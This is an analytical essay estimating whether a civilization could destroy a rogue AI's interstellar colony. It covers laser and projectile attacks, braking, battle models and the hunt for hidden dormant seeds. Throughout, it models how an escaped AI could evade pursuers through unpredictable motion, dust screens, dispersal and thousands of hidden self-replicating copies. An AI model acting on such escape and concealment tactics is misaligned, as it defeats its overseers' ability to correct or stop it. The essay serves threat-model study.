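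In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) found that the top speed of human vehicles had doubled about every 15 years since 1804. If that continued, waiting for faster ships would bring an earlier arrival only for trips that would currently take more than about 22 years. The pursuers' flight takes 20 years, so they would not arrive earlier by waiting.

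The speed of light makes the case against waiting even stronger at this distance. A ship at 0.8c takes 12.5 years to cover 10 light years, which is 7.5 years less than a ship at 0.5c, and a ship at almost light speed would save just under 10. Pursuers who wait 10 years or more for better engines will therefore arrive later than if they had left immediately at 0.5c. The 0.8c ship also needs more than four times as much energy per kilogram to launch as the 0.5c ship, and is harder to stop.

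*SETI in 2022* (2024), a review of research on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, describes an argument by Smith that the first probe to reach a system might be the most advanced. If a rogue AI delayed its launch to build a faster probe, that probe could arrive before a slower one that had left earlier.

Whether the pursuers gain by waiting to gather a larger force depends on which side is growing faster. Suppose the home civilization has a million tonnes of self-replicating industry in year 0, the colony starts with one tonne in year 20, and both double once a year. If the pursuers leave in year 30 and arrive in year 50, home will have grown for 30 years by their launch, and the colony for 30 years by their arrival. Home's industry at launch is therefore a million times the size of the colony's at their arrival, although the pursuers can bring only a small part of it.

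That ratio stays the same for every launch date until home fills its own system in year 38. After that, each year of delay halves it, until year 58. Pursuers who launch then or later will find the colony full too, so further delay hurts them much less, and new stars could make it worthwhile. Pursuers who can't leave by about year 38 therefore have the most to lose by waiting another decade or two.

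All this assumes that the home civilization wants to grow. The draft essay *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* raises the concern that the people who control aligned AI might keep it at home. Nachtrieb and Smith's limits show how much that would restrict growth. An industry confined to Earth can use no more solar power than the planet intercepts. Fusion would not raise the limit much, because at a power of the same order of magnitude, waste heat would bring the surface to the boiling point of water.

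A colony that doubled every year and put everything into thin collectors would pass Earth's solar limit 27 years after landing, in year 47. Earth might not have reached the limit by then. Starting from today's energy use, Earth would reach it in about 60 years at 15 percent growth a year, or about 300 years at 3 percent, according to Nachtrieb and Smith's formula.

A home civilization that stayed on Earth until it had clear proof of danger could easily wait too long. If the colony doubled every year, it would block 1 percent of its star's light in year 71. People at home would see the dimming in year 81, three years after the swarm was complete.

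## Could the colony be destroyed by weapons fired from other stars?

Weapons fired from the pursuers' home star could reach the colony before their ships do. In the standard case the ships arrive in year 50, but a beam fired in year 30 arrives in year 40, and a projectile fired at the same time at 0.9c arrives about a year later. A colony that doubles every year has about a million tonnes of machinery in year 40 and a billion in year 50, so the weapons would hit a much weaker colony than the ships would face.

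### How tightly a beam can focus

Light spreads out after it leaves any laser or mirror, an effect called diffraction. At a distance $L$ it makes a spot of radius

$$r = 1.22\,\frac{\lambda L}{D}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $D$ is the width of the aperture, the mirror or array that the light leaves from. *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), a study of laser-driven spacecraft, uses the same factor of 1.22 for circular arrays. With a wavelength of 1 micrometre and an aperture of 1,000 kilometres, the spot at 10 light years is about 115 kilometres in radius. In Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, it is about 29 million kilometres, or 40 times the radius of the Sun.

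At this wavelength, an aperture would therefore have to be roughly 100 million kilometres wide, about two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to hit a target a few hundred kilometres wide in another galaxy, not "thousands of kilometers across" as Millidge claims. A Dyson swarm could hold a laser array that large, so the intergalactic weapon isn't impossible. The essay's figure for telescopes, which obey the same law, is about right. A telescope 100 times as wide as the Earth-Sun distance could make out a one-kilometre region in Andromeda.

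Very wide arrays also have gaps between their parts, which send much of the light outside the central spot. *Phased-Array Laser Power Beaming from Cislunar Space to the Lunar Surface* (2025) compares small designs at a range of 1,000 kilometres. Its sparse arrays, 5 to 20 metres wide, make spots no smaller than those of dense arrays 1 to 2 metres wide.

A dense laser array would be enough at 10 light years, provided it had enough power. *The Search for Directed Intelligence* (Lubin, 2016) describes square arrays that run on the sunlight falling on them at Earth's distance from the Sun and turn half of it into laser light. By Lubin's formulas, an array 1,000 kilometres wide would deliver about 20 kilowatts per square metre to the colony, or 14 times the sunlight at Earth. That would ruin ordinary electronics but not melt iron. A wider array gathers more light and focuses it more tightly, so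 the intensity rises with the fourth power of the width. An array 10,000 kilometres wide would deliver nearly 200 megawatts per square metre over a patch 19 kilometres across, which no known material could survive for long.

Such an array would cover about four-fifths of the area of Earth's disc. It would also have to hold its shape to within a fraction of a micrometre, far beyond anything built so far. But pursuers who can launch ships at half the speed of light need equipment on a similar scale anyway. Ignoring losses, the array would take a little over a day to supply the energy to launch one 500-ton seed.

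### Aiming with an old picture

The attackers' information is 20 years old when their beam hits, and by then a machine that keeps pushing itself gently in a direction they can't predict could be a long way off. With a steady acceleration $a$ over a time $t$, it moves

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

A target that accelerates at one millionth of a metre per second squared, about a ten-millionth of Earth's gravity, moves 1.3 times the Earth–Sun distance in 20 years. If the attackers spread the Sun's entire output over a disc of that radius to cover everywhere the target could be, each square metre would get only about twice the sunlight that falls on a square metre at Earth. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) also recommends unpredictable courses to protect ships moving near the speed of light.

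This overstates the benefit of jitter because it ignores the star's gravity. A machine orbiting at 1 AU moves at about 30 kilometres per second. Twenty years of jitter changes its speed by about 630 metres per second, which can change the size of its orbit by only about 4 percent. The machine could be anywhere along that orbit, but the attackers would have to search only a ring with about a tenth of the disc's area.

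The attackers also don't have to light the whole area at once. Metal under twice Earth's sunlight radiates the heat away, but a large dose delivered to one patch in a few seconds destroys the metal there. One gigajoule per square metre can vaporise more than a centimetre of steel. At Lubin's efficiency, a complete Dyson swarm at home could give that dose to every part of the 1.3 AU disc in about a week, or to the ring in less than a day. Some machines would drift from unswept areas into swept ones, so they would need several passes.

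A single 10,000-kilometre array would need 56 million years to sweep the disc once. Jitter therefore protects the colony very well against a home civilization with one such laser, but only fairly weakly against one with a Dyson swarm. In the earlier example, where the home civilization filled its own system in year 38, beams from its full swarm could reach the colony in year 48, two years before the ships.

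### Planets and crowded swarms

A planet cannot change course at random to avoid being hit, and astronomers can easily predict its orbit 20 years ahead. In about 80 minutes, the Sun emits enough energy to overcome Mercury's gravity and scatter the whole planet, and in about a week it emits enough to do the same to Earth. Millidge says that a galaxy's combined lasers could vaporise Earth in ten microseconds, but the figures in the essay give a thousand microseconds. Either way, the lasers would be far more powerful than the attackers need, since they only have to burn what is on or near the surface.

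Asteroids are easier to move. Machines on an asteroid one kilometre wide could produce the same jitter by throwing off about 6 percent of its mass at 10 kilometres per second over the 20 years. That takes an average of about 5 gigawatts, or the output of a few large power stations.

Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits, which gives a Dyson swarm all the thrust it needs. At Mercury's distance, sunlight could accelerate Armstrong and Sandberg's bare film at about 4 millimetres per second squared. The heavier collectors in their Mercury plan could reach about 0.008 millimetres per second squared.

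A full swarm has little spare room. According to *Ground to Dust*, if unguided collectors followed random orbits at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, the average collector would initially face a collision about once every two months, but fragments from the first crashes would wreck the swarm in a little over two days. Guidance can prevent this by timing each collector to pass through the gaps between the others, but then the collectors can't each wander at random.

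Collectors in a partial swarm could move much more freely. If the colony had covered a five-hundredth of the sky around its star, as in the Mercury plan after 30 years, an unguided collector would initially collide with another only about once in 80 years. The attackers would also waste nearly all their light on empty space, whereas they would waste very little against a full swarm, because a beam that misses one collector hits another.

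### Projectiles that can steer

A relativistic projectile can correct its aim in flight. At 0.9c, each kilogram carries about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ joules, or 28 megatons of TNT. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) gives 36 megatons for a 150-gram baseball at 0.87c, which is about ten times too high. *MAD with Aliens* correctly gives 3.33 gigatons for a tonne at 0.5c. The pursuers' own ships would therefore be formidable weapons if they didn't brake.

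Jitter gives little protection against a projectile that can track its target and steer. When a projectile travelling at 0.9c is 100 AU from its target, its sensors show where the target was 14 hours earlier, and it will arrive in about 15 hours. Over those 29 hours, the jitter that moved a machine 1.3 AU in 20 years moves it only about 5.5 kilometres. The projectile can correct for that with a sideways speed of about 0.1 metres per second.

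If the colony sees the launch, it gets about 13 months of warning before a weapon traveling at 0.9c arrives. At 0.99c it gets only 37 days, but the launch takes nearly five times as much energy.

A colony that doesn't detect the launch has to find the projectile in flight. *MAD with Aliens* estimates that infrared sensors as good as the Hubble telescope's might detect a primitive interstellar probe at 0.12c from 10 to 20 AU away, 12 to 24 hours before impact. At 0.9c, detection at the same distance would give only 9 to 18 minutes of warning.

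Faster projectiles should be easier to see, because interstellar gas heats them more. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) gives a formula for this heating. At 0.9c, a one-metre cube would absorb about 72 kilowatts on its front face and settle at around 680 kelvin. To an observer straight ahead, its motion would make it look like an object at 3,000 kelvin. Telescopes with a total area of 100 square kilometres could collect about a dozen photons a second of the light it emitted from one light year away, and this light would arrive 40 days before impact. Radar would also help. *Electromagnetic Pulse Scattering by a Spacecraft Nearing Light Speed* (2017) finds that approaching craft are much easier to detect this way than receding ones.

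But a projectile launched from home would have the home star almost directly behind it, and the glare could hide it. To telescopes 50 AU to one side, it would appear more than two arcminutes away from the star. A colony that landed only 21 years earlier might not have telescopes that far out, though an old one could.

Interstellar dust would probably not stop many projectiles. At the dust density Sandberg uses, each square metre of a projectile's front hits about 0.6 milligrams of dust over 10 light years. The impacts release as much energy as 16 tonnes of TNT, but mostly from hundreds of millions of tiny grains. As a rough rule, Sandberg assumes that an impact destroys a probe if it releases more energy than the probe's chemical bonds hold, which is at most about 66 megajoules per kilogram. By that rule, destroying a one-tonne projectile would take a grain of about half a milligram, the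 size of coarse sand, and such grains appear to be rare.

Yurtsever and Wilkinson estimate that the maximum safe speed for an interstellar spacecraft is roughly 0.64c, above which collisions with interstellar gas start to create new particles. A block of metal could tolerate these collisions, but the weapon's sensors and thrusters might need heavy shielding until the final approach.

### Is deflection really cheap?

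Wiblin attributes the defender's advantage mainly to projectiles being "cheap to deflect, expensive to launch". Suppose the colony's lasers reach a projectile one day before impact, when it is about 156 AU away. To make it miss by 1,000 kilometres, they have to give it a sideways speed of about 12 metres per second. If light pressure alone pushes the projectile, and pushes it sideways, this takes about 8 gigajoules per kilogram of projectile, while the launch took about 15 million times as much energy.

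In practice the projectile would usually evaporate first, because 8 gigajoules is more than a hundred times the energy needed to break every bond in a kilogram of diamond. Millidge recommends a nudge on the grounds that destroying the projectile and absorbing its kinetic energy would take a lot of resources. Absorbing the kinetic energy would, but vaporising the projectile takes less than a billionth of the launch energy, and by the next day the vapour would have spread over hundreds of thousands of kilometres.

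These figures include only the light that hits the projectile. From 156 AU, a 1,000-kilometre aperture makes a spot 28 metres in radius, so a projectile with a frontal area of one square metre receives about 1/2,500 of the light. Vaporising it would still take several hundred thousand times less energy than launching it. With a 10-kilometre aperture the advantage falls to a factor of about 70, and with a one-kilometre aperture it disappears. A colony with small lasers would have to wait until the projectile was closer. *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016) finds the same effect for lasers that deflect asteroids by boiling their surfaces. A 50-kilowatt array 4.5 metres wide works from about 150 kilometres away, while a one-metre array must be within about 33 kilometres.

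So Wiblin's claim holds up well for a single projectile, provided the colony has large apertures and sees it coming. An attacker would send many more than one, though, and time them to arrive together. If the colony has $n$ lasers, gets a warning time $t_w$ and needs a time $t_d$ to deal with each projectile, the number it can stop is

$$N = n\,\frac{t_w}{t_d}$$

The colony is more likely to run out of time than energy. With 18 minutes of warning and 10 seconds per target, each laser can stop about 110 projectiles, so the colony needs about 90 lasers to stop 10,000. To vaporise a one-tonne projectile in 10 seconds at the start of the engagement, about 20 AU away, each laser would need a 1,000-kilometre aperture and nearly 300 gigawatts. With 40 days of warning, far fewer lasers could stop the same number of projectiles.

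Launching 10,000 one-tonne projectiles at 0.9c takes about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ joules before losses. A home civilization limited to the sunlight that reaches Earth would need all of it for 77 days. A full Dyson swarm around the Sun would collect that much energy in three milliseconds.

The attackers can also split their projectiles, as Millidge suggests. A one-tonne projectile split into a million pellets carries the same total energy, and each one-gram pellet hits with the force of 28 kilotons of TNT. Splitting gives the colony's lasers far more targets, so the colony has to hit the projectiles before they split. Pellets that small probably couldn't steer, but that matters little if the target is a planet.

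Dust screens would protect the colony against pellets better than more lasers would. Millidge proposes dust "minefields" along likely approaches to a galaxy, and screens for a colony seem to need surprisingly little material. By Sandberg's rule, one half-milligram grain per square metre would break up one-tonne projectiles, and finer dust would be enough to stop the pellets. A screen 1,000 kilometres in radius would need less than 2,000 tonnes of the coarser grains. The colony would have to keep the screen between the target and the incoming projectiles as the target orbits the star, and far enough from the target that the wreckage would miss. The attackers could send a first wave to clear a path through the dust.

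### A landing site, a full swarm and a scattered colony

**A young colony at one site** probably could not survive a determined attack from home. If the colony is on a planet, a 10,000-kilometre array could burn through hundreds of metres of rock a day wherever its beam landed, as long as the vapour didn't block the light. But in year 30 the attackers would not know where to aim, because nobody at home would have seen any factories yet.

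Projectiles launched in year 30 would arrive in year 41 and could search for the factories as they approached. A colony that doubles every five years would then have about 19 tonnes of machinery and almost no defence. One that doubles every year would have about 2 million tonnes, which might include some lasers and a dust screen, but only if it had put resources into building them instead of growing. Several thousand projectiles would have a good chance of overwhelming those defences. If the rogue AI had already moved a seed elsewhere, though, destroying the factories would not end the colony.

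**A saturated Dyson swarm** is surprisingly fragile if unprotected. Lighting the whole swarm at once would do little, because even the full output of an equal star, turned into laser light at Lubin's efficiency, would add only about twice the sunlight the collectors already receive. Concentrating the beams on one patch at a time would work much better. If Armstrong and Sandberg's bare film absorbs a third of the light, such a star supplies enough energy to vaporise all of it in about 40 seconds. The heavier collectors would take about six hours. Re-aiming the beams would slow both attacks. For the film, the attackers would use about four times the energy needed to make it, assuming the 13 megajoules per kilogram used earlier. That factor of four is close to the lower of the two guesses at the cost ratio.

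Projectiles are less suitable, since they would mostly punch holes in thin sheets. They could do more damage to heavy collectors, where the debris might start a chain of collisions.

The colony could easily defend against beams from one direction by keeping its collectors edge-on to the home star. Averaged over the swarm, collectors at that angle could still catch about 79 percent of the light they would catch facing their own star. They would have to stay that way permanently, because a beam would arrive without warning. If attackers fired from two directions, collectors at the best safe angle would catch only half the light, and attacks from three stars in well-chosen directions would leave no safe angle. In the late case, a home civilization that had spread to other stars could therefore cripple the swarm, whereas one confined to its own system might not. A saturated colony could also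 fire back at the home system's planets, which can't dodge.

**A dispersed colony** is the hardest to destroy from a distance. Machines travelling outward at 10 kilometres per second cover about 2 AU a year, so a 30-year-old colony could have some machines 50 AU from its star. A full Dyson swarm around the home star would need about 29 years to deliver a gigajoule per square metre across a disc of that radius, and nearly 12,000 years for a radius of 1,000 AU. Shielding each machine with ten metres of rock would multiply either time by several hundred.

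Projectiles could still hit any machine they detected, but launching one kilogram at 0.9c takes about 18,000 times the energy needed to make the steel for a 500-ton seed. Keeping machines far from the star for safety limits the colony's growth. At 50 AU, a collector gets only 1/2,500 of the sunlight it would get at Earth's distance, so machines there must either burn fuel or grow very slowly.

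## Could an expedition enter the system, win, and remove every copy?

Bombardment can wreck a colony, but holding the system afterwards or searching it for survivors requires ships that stop there. A laser at home can push a ship up to half the speed of light, but the pursuers have no laser at the destination to slow it down, so the ship has to carry its own means of braking.

### Stopping from half the speed of light

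For a ship that brakes with a rocket, the relativistic rocket equation gives the ratio of its mass before braking to its mass afterwards:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\left(\frac{c}{v_e}\,\operatorname{artanh}\frac{v}{c}\right)$$

where $v$ is the speed the ship has to lose and $v_e$ is the speed of its exhaust. Stopping from 0.5c takes a ratio of about 240 if the exhaust leaves at 0.1c, and about 59,000 if it leaves at 0.05c. Halving the exhaust speed squares the ratio.

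The exhaust speed depends on how much of the fuel's mass the engine turns into energy. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated 0.567c for antimatter, 0.084c for fusion and 0.040c for fission, after setting aside 5 percent of the rocket's mass for engines and structure. They then worked out launch masses for their 30-gram replicator. Dividing by 30 grams gives the number of kilograms that must leave home for each kilogram that arrives:

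| Speed to lose | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 2.6 | 670 | 1 million |
| 0.8c | 6.9 | 450,000 | 1 trillion |
| 0.99c | 107 | 43 trillion | about $10^{29}$ |

The fission column assumes that engines extract 90 percent of the energy available in uranium. According to the paper, this may be its least conservative assumption.

A ship that carries a 500-tonne seed and slows down with a fusion rocket weighs about 337,000 tonnes at launch. A home civilization limited to the sunlight that reaches Earth would need all of it for ten months to launch that ship, compared with eleven hours for the seed alone. A civilization with a full Dyson swarm would need 12 milliseconds of the swarm's output to launch the ship. Wiblin's estimate that the equipment for slowing down adds "basically the same amount again" to a ship's mass is far too low for a fusion rocket.

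It is about right for a magnetic sail, a huge loop of superconducting wire whose magnetic field turns back the protons in interstellar gas. Without such a field the gas makes almost no difference. *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) simulated objects flying through it for up to 10 light years and found no meaningful loss of speed. *Propellantless space exploration* (2025) gives the drag on a sail as

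$$F = n\,m_p\,v^2 A$$

where $n$ is the number of particles per cubic metre, $m_p$ is the mass of each and $A$ is the sail's effective area. A sail that throws the protons straight back gets twice this force. At a typical density for the gas clouds near the Sun, a 1,000-tonne ship that brakes steadily from 0.5c over ten years would start out needing a perfect reflector about 140 kilometres in radius.

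A real loop has to be much wider. In *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, Gros (2017) simulated protons flying through the loop's magnetic field. With the current that stops a ship of a given mass in the shortest distance, the loop at first reflects protons only as well as a mirror with 8 percent of the loop's area. The 1,000-tonne ship would therefore need a loop 500 kilometres in radius, and the loop alone would weigh about 1,200 tonnes at the wire weights Gros assumes.

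Larger ships brake better, because the wire's weight grows with the width of the loop while the area grows with the square of the width. Gros's formulas leave out a relativistic correction that is modest at 0.5c. If they still roughly hold at that speed, a 14,000-tonne ship, about half of it sail, could stop within one light year using a loop 3,000 kilometres in radius. But covering that light year would take more than ten years, instead of two without braking, and a colony that doubled every year would grow about 300-fold during the extra time. A 140,000-tonne ship with a loop ten times as wide would cut the delay to ten months.

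These figures are uncertain, partly because Gros got about a quarter of the effective area that an earlier study had found for one test loop, and could not explain the difference. Gas density matters just as much. The clouds around the Sun hold 0.05 to 0.2 protons per cubic centimetre, but the voids between such clouds hold about 0.005. A loop would have to be about twenty times as wide in these voids to stop in the same distance.

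Magnetic sails also work poorly at low speeds. *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (Perakis and Hein, 2016) calculates that a craft of about 8 tonnes would need 40 years to brake from 0.05c with a magnetic sail. Dropping the magnetic sail partway and switching to an electric sail, a set of long charged wires, cuts this to 29 years. Pursuers in a hurry would more likely finish with a rocket. Once a sail has slowed the ship to 500 kilometres per second, a fusion engine needs only about 2 percent of the ship's mass in fuel to finish braking.

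### Braking in full view

A 1,000-tonne ship that brakes over ten years releases an average of about 44 terawatts, roughly twice humanity's current power use. Braking at one Earth gravity would take less than seven months but release nearly 800 terawatts. A fusion rocket that braked over ten years would put out around 680 terawatts, because it also has to accelerate a large amount of fuel.

If the 44 terawatts came out as visible light, the colony could collect about one photon a second from a light year away, using a telescope with a 10-square-metre mirror. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) notes that relativistic beaming can brighten the exhaust of a ship heading towards the observer. At 0.5c, a source that glows evenly in all directions looks about nine times brighter from straight ahead.

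Braking with a sail avoids the bright exhaust but gives off radio waves. The engineer Robert Zubrin estimated in 1995 that a 6-kilometre antenna in space could detect a million-tonne ship braking from 0.1c at a distance of 400 light years. According to Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2012), the range falls by a factor of ten when the mass falls by a factor of a hundred, so a 1,000-tonne ship would be detectable from about 13 light years, which is farther away than the pursuers' home. However, Zubrin assumed much denser gas than there is near the Sun, and a commenter on the Centauri Dreams article pointed out that the solar wind blocks such low frequencies close to a star. The colony would therefore need antennas in its outer system, and it might not have them after 30 years.

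Rockets are also visible from far away. Centauri Dreams' *Our View of a Decelerating Magsail* (2015) reports Zubrin's figure of 1.8 million terawatts for the exhaust of a million-tonne antimatter ship, and says the Hubble telescope could see that exhaust from about 300 light years. *Novel Technosignatures* (2020) lists 80 to 2,000 terawatts of radio emission for his magnetic sails. For a 1,000-tonne ship, that scales down to at most 2 terawatts, so the radio signal would be a small part of the energy the ship sheds. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) cautions that nobody has yet worked out detection limits for real instruments.

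*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* also lists gravitational waves as a signal that no attacker could hide. They are unlikely to reveal an expedition, because *The Search for Technosignatures* describes the signal as extremely small even for very massive spacecraft.

A magnetic sail is also easy to disable at close range. Its wire loop works only while it is cold, and if the limit is 90 kelvin, sunlight would overheat it within about 14 AU of a Sun-like star. A colony laser with a 10-kilometre aperture and 3 gigawatts of power could heat part of the loop that much from 630 AU away, which would stop the current in the whole loop. The pursuers would have to finish using the sail before they came within 630 AU of the laser.

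### What the expedition would meet

Lanchester's square law gives a rough idea of the battle. The engineer Frederick Lanchester worked it out during the First World War for forces that fire aimed shots at each other from a distance. If $A$ attackers each knock out $\alpha$ defenders per day, and $B$ defenders each knock out $\beta$ attackers per day, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A$$

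and the attackers win if $\alpha A^2 > \beta B^2$. Numbers count twice, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force that is outnumbered ten to one needs weapons a hundred times as effective to break even.

Suppose a tonne of weapons is equally effective on both sides, and a tenth of the colony's mass is weapons. The earlier growth table then gives the force the colony would have after a 30-year head start. The last two columns show how long it would take to launch an equal force using the home star's entire output, before losses.

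| Colony's doubling time | Colony's weapons | With fusion brakes | With magnetic sails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6 tonnes | under a millisecond | under a microsecond |
| 1 year | 100 million tonnes | 40 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 6 months | $3 \times 10^{16}$ tonnes | 23,000 years | 70 years |

An expedition of 1,000 tonnes would defeat the slowest-growing colony and lose about 20 kilograms. Against the colony that doubles every year, the expedition would need weapons 10 billion times as effective as the colony's.

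The limit for a small expedition follows from the same assumptions. If the expedition brings a mass $E$ of weapons, the colony grew from a seed of mass $M_0$ and a share $f$ of it is weapons, the pursuers win when the head start is shorter than

$$H = T \log_2 \frac{E}{f M_0}$$

For a 1,000-tonne expedition against a colony grown from a one-tonne seed, this comes to about 13 doublings. In the standard case, the expedition wins only if the colony takes more than 2.3 years to double. In the late case, the colony would have to take more than about 23 years. Sending a thousand times as many ships adds only ten doublings.

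A home civilization with a large industry could still manage the middle row. In the earlier example, home starts with a million tonnes of industry in year 0, doubles it every year, and has about 0.4 percent of a Dyson swarm by year 30. About a week of its output would then be enough to launch 100 million tonnes of ships with fusion brakes. The colony might respond by turning far more than a tenth of itself into weapons, so the pursuers would want several times as many ships.

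They would also have to choose the size of the fleet before they had seen the colony build anything. *MAD with Aliens* warns that an attacker who misjudges how fast the other side is developing may arrive outclassed, and suggests that an advanced civilization might even fake the signs of a weaker one as bait. Here the estimate of the fleet's size would have to cover a range from 6 tonnes of weapons to $3 \times 10^{16}$ tonnes.

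Once a colony is saturated, the pursuers' main problem shifts from the number of ships to the colony's ability to make weapons with far less energy than they need to send theirs. At the 13 megajoules per kilogram used earlier for steel, launching a kilogram of weapons at 0.5c takes about a billion times as much energy as making one on the spot. In the late case, a colony that doubles every year has its star's full output to use for 242 years. No plausible advantage in skill makes up for that, so a direct invasion from one home system would fail.

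Lanchester's law assumes that losses build up gradually, but a single relativistic projectile could destroy many machines at once. The law also fits poorly when both sides fire blindly into a volume where targets are hiding, because fighting strength then grows only in proportion to numbers. A small force with better weapons would do less badly in that case, though one with equal weapons would still lose to a larger force.

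Bombardment just before the landing would change the odds much more. Suppose the colony doubles every year, and projectiles from home destroy 99.9 percent of it in year 41. It would recover to about a million tonnes by year 50. A second wave launched in year 39 would arrive with the ships, and if it also destroyed 99.9 percent, about 1,000 tonnes would remain. The 1,000-tonne expedition would win easily if a tenth of what remained of the colony was weapons, and would face an even fight if all of it was. Wiblin takes a similar view of wars between galaxies. He thinks invasion fleets could at best matter late, after other weapons have badly weakened the defender. No one knows whether projectiles could reliably destroy 99.9 percent of a colony. Also, ships that took eight years longer to brake would find the colony about 300 times larger.

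### Building the army nearby

Pursuers who can't carry an army across 10 light years could instead send a small payload that builds the army at the other end. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* includes a version of this plan, in which one self-replicating probe makes thousands of drones inside the defender's system, each requiring few resources. The pursuers would then need the same resources per weapon as the colony.

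The expedition could stop 0.1 light years from the colony. Its information about the colony would then be only 0.2 years old when its beam arrived. The jitter that moves a machine 1.3 AU in 20 years would move it about 20,000 kilometres in that time, so the area the expedition had to cover for each target would be 100 million times smaller than from home. A laser 100 kilometres wide would focus as tightly on the colony as one 10,000 kilometres wide at home.

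At that distance, about 6,300 AU from the star, the base would have to get its materials from comets, if the star has a cloud of them like the one thought to surround the Sun. Comets contain ice, rock and carbon compounds, but sunlight there is 40 million times weaker than at Earth, so the base would need fusion for power. If the ice has as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater, fusing the deuterium in each kilogram of ice would yield about 3 gigajoules, enough to make around 230 kilograms of steel.

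Fuel would limit a long war, though not a young base. Fusing the deuterium in an Earth mass of ice would release only about as much energy as a Sun-like star puts out in 18 months. If the reactors could burn ordinary hydrogen, the same ice would supply more than 20,000 times as much energy.

Time is a bigger difficulty. A 500-tonne base that started in year 50 would face a billion-tonne colony, and if both doubled every year, the colony would remain two million times larger until it reached saturation in year 78. The colony would probably notice the base long before then. Braking ships reveal where they stop, and an infrared telescope of 1,000 square metres near the star would receive about four photons a second from the base even if it radiated only one gigawatt at room temperature.

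The colony could hit the base in a year with a projectile at 0.1c, which would take only about a thirtieth of the energy of one at 0.5c. By then the base would have grown to little more than 1,000 tonnes. The colony would have a strong reason to strike first, because the base would never again be so easy to destroy. The pursuers could respond by founding a hundred bases on separate comets, so that the colony would have to find them all, or by arriving right after a bombardment had destroyed the colony's telescopes.

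A base at a neighbouring star would be safer and have far more power. Stars near the Sun are on average about 3.6 light years from their nearest neighbour, based on the earlier count of 3,000 stars within 58 light years. Light from the new base would take 3.6 years to reach the colony, and a projectile fired back at 0.9c would take another 4 years to arrive. By the time it arrived, a 500-tonne seed that doubled every year would have grown into nearly 100,000 tonnes of industry, perhaps including some defences.

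Growing to a full swarm takes much longer. Even around a dim star with a hundredth of the Sun's output, a 500-tonne seed would need about 42 doublings. Pursuers who landed around year 50 would finish soon after year 90, more than a decade after the colony had filled its own system. One such star would give them too little power to overwhelm the colony. Attacks from bases at three well-placed neighbouring stars could still leave the colony's collectors with no safe angle, if the rogue AI had not settled those stars first.

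### What survival would cost the colony

A colony that expected to lose the battle could still prepare for some of its machines to survive.

Anything that doesn't need to run is easy to bury, because an asteroid already has the rock. A working factory is much harder to bury because its heat has to get out. One that used a gigawatt would need about two square kilometres of radiators at room temperature, all easy to see and exposed to attack. Solar collectors can't be buried either, because they need light.

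Moving industry away from the star is a much greater disadvantage because solar collectors receive less light there. At Mercury's distance, one of the heavy collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan could take about five hours to generate the energy used to produce its materials, assuming 13 megajoules per kilogram and a third of the light turned into useful power. At 50 AU, it would take about nine years. Much thinner film would shorten both times.

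Spare factories that stay cold until an attack are hard to spot, but they add nothing to growth while idle. If a colony that would otherwise double every year put a tenth of its output into such reserves, after 30 years it would be an eighth of the size it would have reached without them. If it put half its output into reserves, it would have about 33,000 tonnes instead of a billion, and an ordinary expedition might beat it.

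Hidden seeds are the exception, because they take almost none of the colony's resources once it has grown quickly for a while. A thousand seeds of 500 tonnes each would total half a million tonnes. Making them would use about six hours of the billion-tonne colony's growth, or a little over a day's growth including the energy to launch them at 10 kilometres per second.

### Finding the last seed

Suppose that the expedition wins, and that it has a probability $p$ of finding each of $N$ hidden seeds. If the searches are independent, the probability of finding them all is

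$$P = p^N$$

If there are 1,000 seeds and searchers have a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one, they have a 37 percent chance of finding them all. To raise that to 95 percent, their chance of missing any given seed could be no more than about 1 in 20,000. With a million seeds at 99.9 percent each, the chance of finding them all is effectively zero.

*MAD with Aliens* uses similar arithmetic to calculate an attacker's risk of retaliation. The attacker must identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, destroy the victim's ability to strike back and avoid provoking anyone else. If each of these has a 95 percent chance of success, the attacker still faces an 18.5 percent chance of retaliation. At 90 percent each, that risk rises to 34 percent.

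Assuming that each seed is found or missed independently can make the problem look harder than it is. If the rogue AI hid every seed by the same method, searchers who worked out that method or captured records might find them all. The assumption can also make the problem look too easy, because it suggests that a second sweep would catch nearly everything the first one missed. A second sweep can find seeds missed by bad luck, but not seeds that the instruments can't detect.

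A small colony can hide far fewer copies. The colony that doubles every five years has grown to only 64 tonnes after 30 years, so it could have hidden no more than about 63 copies of its one-tonne seed. If the searchers had a 99.9 percent chance of finding each copy, they would have a 94 percent chance of finding them all.

The best way to find a working machine is by its waste heat, and *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* points out that scattering an industry doesn't reduce the total heat it gives off. A seed that used one kilowatt would send about two infrared photons a second into a 10-square-metre telescope 1 AU away, before allowing for background light. The occupier would need about 4 billion of these telescopes to have one within 1 AU of every point out to 1,000 AU from the star. At a tonne each, they would weigh about a hundred-millionth as much as a full Dyson swarm, so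 an occupier who had rebuilt the colony's industry could easily build them.

The colony could hide a seed from such a search by switching it off. At 1,000 AU, an inert object settles at about 9 kelvin. A seed 10 metres across would then radiate around a tenth of a watt, the same as a lump of ice of that size. Radar might detect it but would also detect every natural boulder, so the searchers would have to inspect them one by one. Even near Earth's orbit, astronomers have catalogued only a small fraction of the ten-metre bodies.

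Sunlight can restart a dormant seed, so the seed doesn't need a powered clock. If its orbit runs from the inner system out to 1,000 AU, it returns about every 11,000 years. Radiation would damage its electronics in the meantime, though a thick layer of rock would reduce the damage. Nobody has built a complex machine that works after that long.

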